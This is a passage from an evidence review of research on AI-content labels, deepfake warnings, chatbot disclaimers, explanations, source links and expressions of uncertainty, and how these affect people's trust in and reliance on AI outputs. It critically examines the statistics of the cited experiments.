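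Forgetting the label seems a less likely explanation, at least in the short run. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, people who watched labelled videos of President Biden later remembered correctly whether a statement came from a deepfake or a real video 93.8% of the time for deepfakes and 84.2% of the time for real videos. They more often misremembered real statements as fake than fake statements as real. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports another study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully restore that support.

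Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that platforms should consider removing malicious deepfakes as well as labelling them. They also found that a false deepfake warning made people less likely to rely on a genuine video of a confession, so a guilty official could benefit from getting a real recording flagged as fake.

### Content without a label

When some content carries a label, readers may assume that the rest is authentic or true. Researchers call this the implied truth effect for fact-check labels and implied authenticity for AI labels. The inference is partly reasonable. In the invented feed of 1,000 posts, 20% of the images are AI-generated. If the platform labels half of these, only about 11% of the unlabelled images are AI-generated, so readers have good reason to be more confident that an unlabelled image is a photograph. But about 11% of the unlabelled posts make false claims, compared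 with 12% of the whole feed, so the missing label gives readers almost no reason to believe a post's claim.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people do draw the unjustified conclusion. When labels were in use, participants became more susceptible to false claims accompanied by human-made images. Better detection wouldn't solve this problem, because the labelling system had correctly left those images unlabelled.

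Incomplete labelling makes the problem worse. Höltervennhoff and colleagues explain that most platforms rely on users to disclose AI-generated content. Some also read C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin and editing history, but taking a screenshot removes it. People who want to deceive have the strongest reasons to skip disclosure and strip the metadata, so the most harmful fakes may be unlabelled.

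Other evidence suggests that labels and warnings can make people trust unlabelled content less. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general warning about deepfakes lowered guilt ratings for both the genuine confession and the fake one. It did not significantly change whether people thought the video they had watched was fake. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, people who saw the deepfake warning also rated the accompanying voiceover as less reliable. However, the voiceover played at the start of the flagged video, so viewers could reasonably have assumed the warning applied to it too.

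These findings may be compatible. A general warning doesn't identify which items are fake, so it gives people a reason to doubt all of them, while labels on particular items give people a reason to trust the unlabelled ones. If this is right, adding a general warning to a labelling system could offset some of the misplaced trust in unlabelled posts, but it would also reduce trust in true posts. An experiment would need to use a realistic feed and measure trust over weeks to show which effect is larger.

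### The meta-analysis

The largest synthesis of this research comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium based in Switzerland. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises the panel's meta-analysis, which statistically combines 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants, on AI-generated misinformation and the measures against it. On average, labels modestly reduced the perceived credibility of content, but the effects varied so widely with medium, design and context that the panel advises against relying on labels alone.

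Giving people corrective information before they encountered misinformation had the most consistent effect. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), who both work for the panel, write in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that this information includes short explanations of how AI generates content, reminders that it makes errors, and prompts to think about accuracy. They report reductions in credibility of 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, this would move an average rating down to between the 43rd and 33rd percentile of the original ratings.

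That range overlaps with the 0.14 to 0.34 that Wittenberg and colleagues found for labels on misleading images, so the advantage of preventive information seems to be more its consistency than its strength. The reported benefit also concerns only belief in misinformation, so it doesn't show whether these measures changed belief in true content.

The panel found that more recent studies report higher credibility for AI-generated text but more scepticism about AI-generated images and video. Valenzuela and Herasimenka argue that text is therefore the more urgent risk. If so, the findings of Gallegos and colleagues are discouraging, because they suggest that labelling text does little to reduce its influence. Valenzuela and Herasimenka also caution that most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, and from controlled experiments rather than real feeds.

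### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Wang and colleagues measured several outcomes in the same readers, using the same label and article. Accuracy ratings fell by 0.16 points, while support for the policy hardly changed. Wittenberg and colleagues likewise found that one label reduced belief in a post without significantly reducing willingness to share it. A study that measures only credibility is therefore likely to make a label look more effective than one that measures opinions or behaviour.

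The medium probably matters too. Learning that AI generated an image of an explosion removes the image's value as evidence, but an argument for paying student athletes can be just as good whoever wrote it. This would explain why labels lowered belief in Wittenberg and colleagues' images but not the persuasiveness of Gallegos and colleagues' messages. It explains the deepfake confessions less well, because they also lost their value as evidence but still influenced about half of the warned viewers. None of these experiments presented the same claim in different media, so the role of the medium remains an inference.

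The labels also varied greatly in wording and position. Gallegos and colleagues credited an expert AI model, Wang and colleagues named ChatGPT at the end of an article, and Clark and Lewandowsky showed their warning before the video. Wittenberg and colleagues used a small banner below the image, which some participants said they had not noticed at first. More people would probably miss it in a busy feed. The large effects in Spearing and colleagues' experiments came from a warning that the content was probably false, shown alone for at least five seconds. Few platforms show warnings like this for ordinary AI images.

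People also respond differently to the same label. Among older Americans in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the message shifted attitudes about 3 points less when it was labelled as AI-written than when it was labelled as human-written, although this was one of several subgroup comparisons. In the study of Biden videos, Republicans and people who liked Biden less better remembered which statements were fake, perhaps because they had examined the videos more critically.

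Attitudes may have changed since most of these experiments. Wittenberg and colleagues collected their data in 2023, and Gallegos and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and the Chinese team collected theirs in the first half or middle of 2024. At that time, 53% of the British participants Wang and colleagues asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. If familiarity with AI reduces the penalty, as Wang and colleagues' short explanation of it seemed to, the same label may now do less to reduce the credibility of true articles, but also less to make people doubt false ones.

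## Warning people that AI can make mistakes

A general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears under every answer, so it does not show which ones are wrong. Experiments have found little evidence that general warnings change behaviour, although two found signs that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Specific warnings give people more to act on, but there is less evidence for them than some summaries suggest.

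### The standard warning

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three clinical cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The researchers had written every case to fit both. The students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had rejected. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." All the students could then change their answers.

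Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a change in the two groups, was 1.09 (1 means no difference), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 2.59. The warning could therefore have cut the students' use of the advice from 15.3% of cases to about 8%, or raised it to about 32%. That range is too wide to support the conclusion in the trial's title.

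The students also had little overreliance to correct. They kept their own diagnosis about 85% of the time, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already too low for a warning to reduce it much further. Students who changed their diagnosis were not necessarily making a mistake, since both diagnoses fitted the case. The warning may have had some effect on their thinking. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

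An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers from ChatGPT. Six answers were true, six contained small fabrications and six contained glaring ones. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. These participants rated the fabricated answers as less accurate than other participants did, but did not rate the true answers significantly lower.

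A good warning should produce this pattern, but the effect was small, and the fabrications were unusually easy to spot. In one set of answers, the true version described something as white, the mildly false version as pale violet and the very false version as neon green. Someone told to look for errors can find that kind without special knowledge, but an invented court case or a wrong drug dose looks much like a real one. Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer, and the warning led to more dislikes but had no significant effect on likes or shares. The experiment didn't test whether people would follow a wrong answer when making a decision.

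### A disclaimer compared with two other designs

Bo, Wan and Anderson measured overreliance and underreliance in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a preregistered experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was right about half the time.

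One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer to verify it and adapt it to their problem. A third saw red and pink highlighting on the words the model had generated with lower confidence. The fourth received an implicit answer, a form of cognitive forcing that gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion.

The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

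| Form of advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 14 points |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 21 points |

Highlighting and the implicit answer significantly reduced overreliance. They also seem to have increased under-reliance, but not significantly. The disclaimer reduced overreliance less, with a borderline effect (p = 0.05), but it was the only design that significantly improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

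That result is fragile. Bo and colleagues compared three designs with plain advice on three measures, once for the logic questions and at three cut-offs for the estimates. Of these 36 comparisons, about two would be significant by chance even if no design had any effect. The researchers did not correct for this and acknowledge that doing so could change which results count as significant. Correcting for only the three comparisons of this ratio would have required a p-value below about 0.017. None of the designs significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers.

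The disclaimer's benefit did not extend to the jar task, where people who saw it moved less towards the advice but did not become significantly better at separating helpful advice from harmful advice. The implicit answer had clearer effects. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, the implicit answer reduced reliance on harmful advice from 85% to 57%, but it also increased the share of helpful advice that people ignored from 9% to 33%. Some people may have decided that finishing the calculation was not worth the effort.

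The researchers also asked people how confident they were before and after reading the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones. Highlighting did not prevent this. In the disclaimer group, people who followed wrong advice gained less confidence than people who followed right advice (p = 0.04), which is what a warning should achieve. On the estimates, only the implicit answer led to larger gains in confidence after right decisions than after wrong ones.

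### Less trust, but the same conclusions

A warning can make people trust AI less without protecting them from a particular false claim. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) showed this in two experiments. In the first, most of the 603 American participants read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone.

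One group then saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer. Another group had first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI systems produce biased or invented information. Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about trickle-down economics and how much they trusted AI-generated information in general.

The disclaimer did not significantly change either rating. The passage lowered trust in AI but did not significantly reduce agreement with the article's position. Under the researchers' assumptions about how large an effect might be, the data on agreement were nearly six times as likely if the message had no effect as if it had one, and this was true for both messages. This is moderate evidence that the messages had little effect on agreement, and it is more informative than the medical trial's wide interval.

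The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article containing invented experts and statistics. It also used a longer passage about the weaknesses of AI and added a correction. The correction told people after they had read the article that fact-checking had found some of its arguments misleading, and it briefly described the main criticisms of trickle-down economics. The reported statistics imply these effects on agreement:

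| What people read | Effect on agreement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Misleading article, compared with a neutral text | +0.85 |
| General passage about AI before the article | −0.25 (not significant) |
| Correction after the article | −0.36 |
| Passage before and correction after | −0.65 |

The researchers conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence, but their data don't establish this. An effect of about 0.2 standard deviations remained. It was not significantly different from zero, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

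Spearing and colleagues suggest that the general passage made people suspicious without giving them enough knowledge of economics to find the flaws. People also find it hard to judge an AI's reliability from its arguments alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. A general warning doesn't provide this feedback, so people who take it seriously may still not know when to apply it.

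### Saying where the errors are

A warning can be more useful if it describes when a system tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Each task had three groups of about 25 people: one worked without AI, one saw an AI's suggestions, and one saw the suggestions with notes about the AI's weak points.

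Each person judged 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 items of one difficult type and 1 of 5 of another. The notes appeared on these ten difficult items and gave either the AI's accuracy for that type or how often it confused two classes.

The notes helped most clearly with photographs of two similar woodpeckers, where the AI was right only 20% of the time. People who saw its suggestions without notes did worse on these photographs than people who had no AI. The notes removed that disadvantage. But they did not significantly improve performance on the difficult items in the other two tasks.

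Even precise information may not be enough. For hotel reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the AI was right 20% of the time. There were only two possible verdicts, so participants could have been right 80% of the time by always reversing the AI's verdict. Those who saw the notes did not do significantly better on these reviews, perhaps because they didn't realise they could use the 20% figure this way. A note saying "the opposite verdict is usually right" might have helped more.

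People who saw these descriptions were more accurate overall than people without AI on two of the three tasks, but they were not significantly more accurate on any task than people who saw only the AI's suggestions. The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Blanchard and colleagues, who consider general warnings the weakest measure they reviewed, credit the descriptions with improving error-checking and appropriate reliance across all three tasks, which is a broader claim than these results support.

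Experiments that directly compared general and specific messages also don't show which works better. Spearing and colleagues found no significant difference between their general passage and their correction. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the general disclaimer did at least as well as highlighting particular words. But the highlighting showed only where the model's choice of words was uncertain, which is a poor guide to whether a claim is false.

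### Flags on individual answers

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested specific warnings outside the laboratory. They built a browser extension in which a second AI model checks each answer from ChatGPT or Claude and flags possible problems, such as made-up information, overconfidence or flattery. Forty-five frequent chatbot users ran it for two weeks, with the flags hidden in the first week and visible in the second.

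Of the 45 participants, 44 agreed that the extension had made them more aware of possible harms, but their messages changed little. They asked for sources, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of the answers with hidden flags and 10.8% of those with visible flags. The difference was not significant when the researchers compared each person's two weeks. Participants may have checked answers elsewhere without mentioning it in the chat, and in a later survey 26 said they now verified more than before the study. There was no control group, so other differences between the weeks could have affected the results.

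The extension flagged about 44% of answers, and participants found about a third of the visible flags they rated unhelpful. The checking model can also miss errors. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", which resembles the extra credibility that unlabelled posts can gain when other posts carry labels. A user who treats the absence of a flag as approval is relying partly on the checker instead of the chatbot, and the checker may not be reliable.

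### Habituation

Most people who use chatbots see the same warning many times. Habituation is the weakening of a response to something encountered repeatedly. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes brain-imaging research by Anderson and colleagues in which people saw computer security warnings repeatedly. Over time, activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell, and people paid less attention to the warnings.

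People who have learned to ignore warnings in one program may also ignore similar ones elsewhere, so a new user may overlook a chatbot's disclaimer from the start. Attention recovers after a period without the warning, and changing the warning's appearance slows the decline in attention. These findings suggest showing warnings rarely and varying their appearance, rather than keeping a permanent line under the text box.

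This research concerned security messages, and none of the experiments on general AI warnings described here lasted long enough to test whether the same thing happens with chatbots. Bo and colleagues showed participants their disclaimer on four questions and acknowledge that its effect may fade with regular use. Their result is therefore more relevant to someone who uses a tutoring chatbot twice a term than to someone who uses ChatGPT every day.

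### Can a disclaimer increase trust?

A disclaimer might make a chatbot seem honest, just as admitting weaknesses can make a person seem honest. Blanchard and colleagues cite consumer research that gives some support to the general idea. It found that thinking about a seller's tactics can make people trust the seller more when the tactics seem credible. They add that nobody has studied whether users see an AI adviser's disclaimers as credible or manipulative.

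In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) claims to have found this effect, which he calls a transparency paradox. He had 52 people each rate about ten short texts on finance, medicine or AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, while others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. The evidence for the paradox comes from participants' written comments. He says some participants took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty, but he describes only one such comment and does not say how many people made them.

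Todkar's ratings do not establish that disclaimers increase trust. That would require comparing trust in AI texts with and without a disclaimer, but he reports only the average across all the AI texts, which was 3.84 out of 5. People therefore found the texts fairly credible, but the average does not show whether the disclaimers were the reason.

Todkar also found that people who saw a banner on an AI text rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.11 out of 5, while those who saw no disclaimer rated it at 3.12. Todkar suggests that people had stopped noticing banners. But people who saw no disclaimer could not have been influenced by one, so it is unclear what the question measured. The study also did not test repeated exposure over time.

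Larger experiments do not support the paradox that a disclaimer increases trust. ChatGPT's disclaimer did not significantly change trust in Spearing and colleagues' first experiment, though the data could not rule out a small effect. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who saw plain advice rated it more accurate and helpful, on average, than any other group, including those who saw a disclaimer. Some people may well take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, but there is no good evidence that this outweighs its other effects.

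### The decline of medical disclaimers

While researchers were testing disclaimers, AI models were producing fewer of them. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. It searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

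| Year of model's release | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and models from the same year differed greatly. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2.5%. Two of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never included one. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest on questions about medication safety and drug interactions (2.5%), where an error could do serious harm.

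The researchers also had models interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. Even if the other three models included none, the average across all four would be about 10%. The decline therefore appears to have been smaller than reported.

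Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though it can protect a patient just as well. They also tested the models through developer interfaces, so their figures don't cover any fixed warning a company displays in its own app. Companies have since replaced the models in the study, the newest of which date from early 2025.

The study cannot show why disclaimers declined. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks companies may be removing them to win trust and increase use. Or developers may have considered disclaimers less necessary as models improved. For medical images, more accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), but this doesn't show that accuracy was the reason.

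Sharma and colleagues recommend mandatory disclaimers that vary with the seriousness of the case. Varying them could slow habituation, and a warning about a dangerous drug combination would give a patient a reason to call a pharmacist. The study shows that disclaimers disappeared, but it didn't measure how patients responded, so it can't establish how much protection the disclaimers had given.

### Warnings and liability

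A company may display a warning to protect itself as well as its users. The best-known case on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a Canadian tribunal in 2024. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for misleading information from the chatbot on its website, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site.

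The decision suggests that a company cannot always expect customers to check its chatbot's answers against other pages on its website. It does not settle whether a clear warning beside the chatbot would have changed the outcome, because the argument that Blanchard and colleagues describe was about who was responsible for the chatbot, not the effect of a disclaimer. Courts elsewhere may also rule differently. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclosure may reduce a company's liability but appears to offer limited protection.

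Responsibility can also fall on the person who uses the AI. Courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations, treating this as a failure of their professional duty to check. A warning to check important information does not excuse such users, and might even make it harder for them to argue that they didn't know the risk.

Someone who has read that a chatbot is as good as a lawyer has less reason to heed a small warning that it makes mistakes. Such advertising can also create a legal problem for the company. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 after it marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence.

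## Showing explanations, sources and uncertainty

An explanation can help someone find an error, or it can make a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and it wrongly says yes. If it adds that Brazil has about 213 million people and the continent about 430 million, a reader who compares the numbers will see that the true share is about half. If it adds only accurate remarks about Brazil's large cities, the answer seems better supported but is no easier to check.

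The population figures come from a real ChatGPT answer used in an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers prepared 12 wrong answers with explanations, and only three contained a contradiction like this one that could alert readers to the error.

### Explanations and sources compared

Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions about obscure facts. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer included a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

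| Added to the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

When Theta gave only an answer, people accepted its wrong answers more often than its right ones. This was because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

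Explanations increased acceptance of both right answers (by 11 points) and wrong answers (by 4.6 points), and the researchers report no significant difference between the two increases. Explanations therefore reduced under-reliance but increased overreliance, without clearly changing how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and increased acceptance of right ones by 6. The increase was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was (p = 0.002). When Theta added an explanation to the sources, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when it added nothing.

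The best design depends on how often the chatbot is right. With Theta, which was right 50% of the time, people gave the right answer 52.6% of the time when shown sources alone and 51.5% when shown both sources and an explanation. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would be right 71% of the time with sources alone, 75% with an explanation alone and 77% with both. These last figures are only illustrative, because few everyday questions are chosen to mislead, and people would probably learn to trust such an accurate chatbot more.

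People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. But they accepted about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so a contradictory explanation was probably little better than none. The contradictions also occurred on only three questions, and the researchers did not vary them experimentally, so something else about those questions may have made people doubtful.

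### Whether people open the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link, while 45 clicked on at least one in all four of the tasks that had them. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who saw the links but didn't open them and about 20% for people who had no links. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect how careful they were.

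Links can also affect trust when people don't open them. Some participants said that sources made an answer more credible, and others said that a lack of sources was a warning sign. When sources were added to wrong answers, people's average confidence after receiving one rose from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, even though they accepted fewer wrong answers overall. A chatbot that cites bad sources could therefore gain trust it doesn't deserve.

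The sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which AI search engines often attached inaccurate citations or made statements their sources didn't support, and in which ChatGPT invented medical references. Their results therefore show how well links work when they lead to good information, but not what happens when a page repeats the chatbot's error.

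In a smaller study of 16 people using ChatGPT, checking sources helped one participant correct a wrong answer. The participant asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted the answer at first. The participant then checked the sources, which gave the board size needed for the calculation, and corrected the result.

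### The cost of checking

Research on older AI systems found that explanations can increase trust without improving judgment. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran experiments on three datasets with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People performed better with the AI than alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

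In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed a reason for such results. Someone who receives an AI's answer can accept it, work out the answer alone, or use the explanation to check it. Accepting takes the least effort. People have little reason to use the explanation if checking the answer with it takes as much work as solving the problem. Explanations should therefore help when they make checking much easier than solving the problem.

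The account implies a simple rule for when checking is worthwhile:

Chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals the error × benefit of correcting it > cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a path led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the error. Participants first practised with feedback on which answers were right.

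In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the route reduced overreliance on large mazes (50 × 50 squares) but made no clear difference on small (10 × 10) or medium (25 × 25) ones. Large mazes take a long time to solve, but following a highlighted route is still fairly easy, so the explanation saves much more effort on them.

In other experiments, the researchers changed how the explanation was presented. When they replaced the highlighted route with written directions ("left, up, right, up"), overreliance was higher than with highlighting and no different from when people saw no explanation. When they coloured the rest of the route blue after it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.

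In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when each correctly solved maze earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a check that catches every error is worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

The results fit the account well, but the maze is an unusually favourable case. Every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw, so people needed only patience to find it. An explanation from a language model may be easy to read and still contain no sign of the error. Such an explanation makes checking easier but also less likely to reveal a mistake.

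Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes three qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if it seems coherent to people, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and useful if it helps people achieve their goal. Language models easily produce plausible explanations, but these may be neither faithful nor useful. Even a faithful explanation might not help someone check a date or a drug dose, because knowing how a model reached an answer is different from having evidence for it.

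Blanchard and colleagues apply the same reasoning to sources. They say that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but people rarely clicked the links, which suggests that even opening a link can be too much effort. Showing the evidence beside the answer would remove the need to click.

### Evidence beside the answer

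*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested evidence in this form with 208 participants. They imagined having to publish verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each of eight claims, they saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes they could open to see the documents it had used. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

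One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents. A third group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | All documents opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
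| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. But people used wrong verdicts 4 points more often with an explanation of the verdict than with none, close to the 4.6-point increase in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Warren and colleagues designed their study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed an increase this small.

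People used the evidence far more than participants in earlier studies had used links. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. However, all three groups had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance. People may also have rarely relied on wrong verdicts partly because they could choose to do more research and so avoid a decision without penalty, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had to answer yes or no.

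The task also encouraged reading. In early trials, people read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the instructions and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to it. Someone checking a train time on a phone is unlikely to be so thorough. People who saw an explanation were also less likely to open all the documents, perhaps because they treated it as a summary. This saves time if the explanation is accurate, but fewer people would notice an inaccurate one.

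Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources so that people's opinions of particular publishers wouldn't affect the results. Many participants wanted those names and tried to judge reliability from the writing instead. Some trusted documents more because they contained statistics, even though the documents didn't show where the numbers came from. A chatbot that presents evidence should therefore show who published it, though users may still give too much weight to precise numbers.

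### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot can also state its uncertainty in words. In September 2023, researchers asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, while the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. In two of the AI groups, a random half of the answers expressed uncertainty. One of these groups saw first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Everyone could search the web.

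People who saw only confident AI answers got 63.9% of the questions right. Uncertain wording in the first person raised this to 72.8%, while the rise to 67.9% with impersonal uncertain wording was not significant. The group without AI scored highest, at 74.2%, since 93% of its answers drew on a web search, compared with 19% in the group that saw only confident answers.

The researchers also compared confident and uncertain answers within the same group. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

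| Wording of uncertain answers | AI right: confident answer | AI right: uncertain answer | AI wrong: confident answer | AI wrong: uncertain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Both types of wording helped when the AI was wrong and did some harm when it was right. This happened even though the researchers had added the wording at random, so expressions of doubt were unrelated to whether the answer was correct. The wording probably had these effects because doubt made people check. In the first-person group, people reported using a web search for 34% of uncertain answers and 23% of confident ones. Expressions of doubt would probably help less where people couldn't look anything up.

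Based on these figures, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, first-person doubt improves decisions when the answers it accompanies are right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal doubt, the threshold is about 57%. These estimates are imprecise and come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that adding "I'm not sure" to every answer from a highly accurate chatbot would do more harm than good.

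The exact phrase matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people chose to rely on an answer to a trivia question, instead of looking it up, depending on how it was introduced. Some of the results were:

| Phrase introducing the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
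| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages rise in steps of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little. But "I'm not sure" was the chat models' most common expression of doubt in the study, and the version with "maybe" made almost everyone look the answer up. If a model uses that phrase for an answer that is 80% likely to be right, most people will ignore useful advice. "I'm pretty sure" would convey that level of confidence better.

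In the medical experiment, first-person doubt had a much smaller effect, lowering agreement with the AI's answer from 79.5% to 73.4%. But that experiment measured participants' final answers, which could match the AI's even after they had checked it, while the trivia experiment measured whether participants relied on an answer or looked it up.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to avoid such phrases. On a five-point scale, people who saw first-person doubt rated their inclination to use the medical system in future at 2.9, compared with 3.3 for people who saw only confident answers. Impersonal doubt did not have this effect, but it did less to improve accuracy.

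### Showing where the doubt lies

Uncertainty signals are more useful when they apply to a particular claim. In the car-buying experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti et al., 2023), people searched more for information when the AI search tool signalled low confidence in particular measurements. They knew which number to check, and checking was fairly easy because the web already had many pages comparing specific pairs of cars. But searching more improves a decision only if people find the right number and use it.

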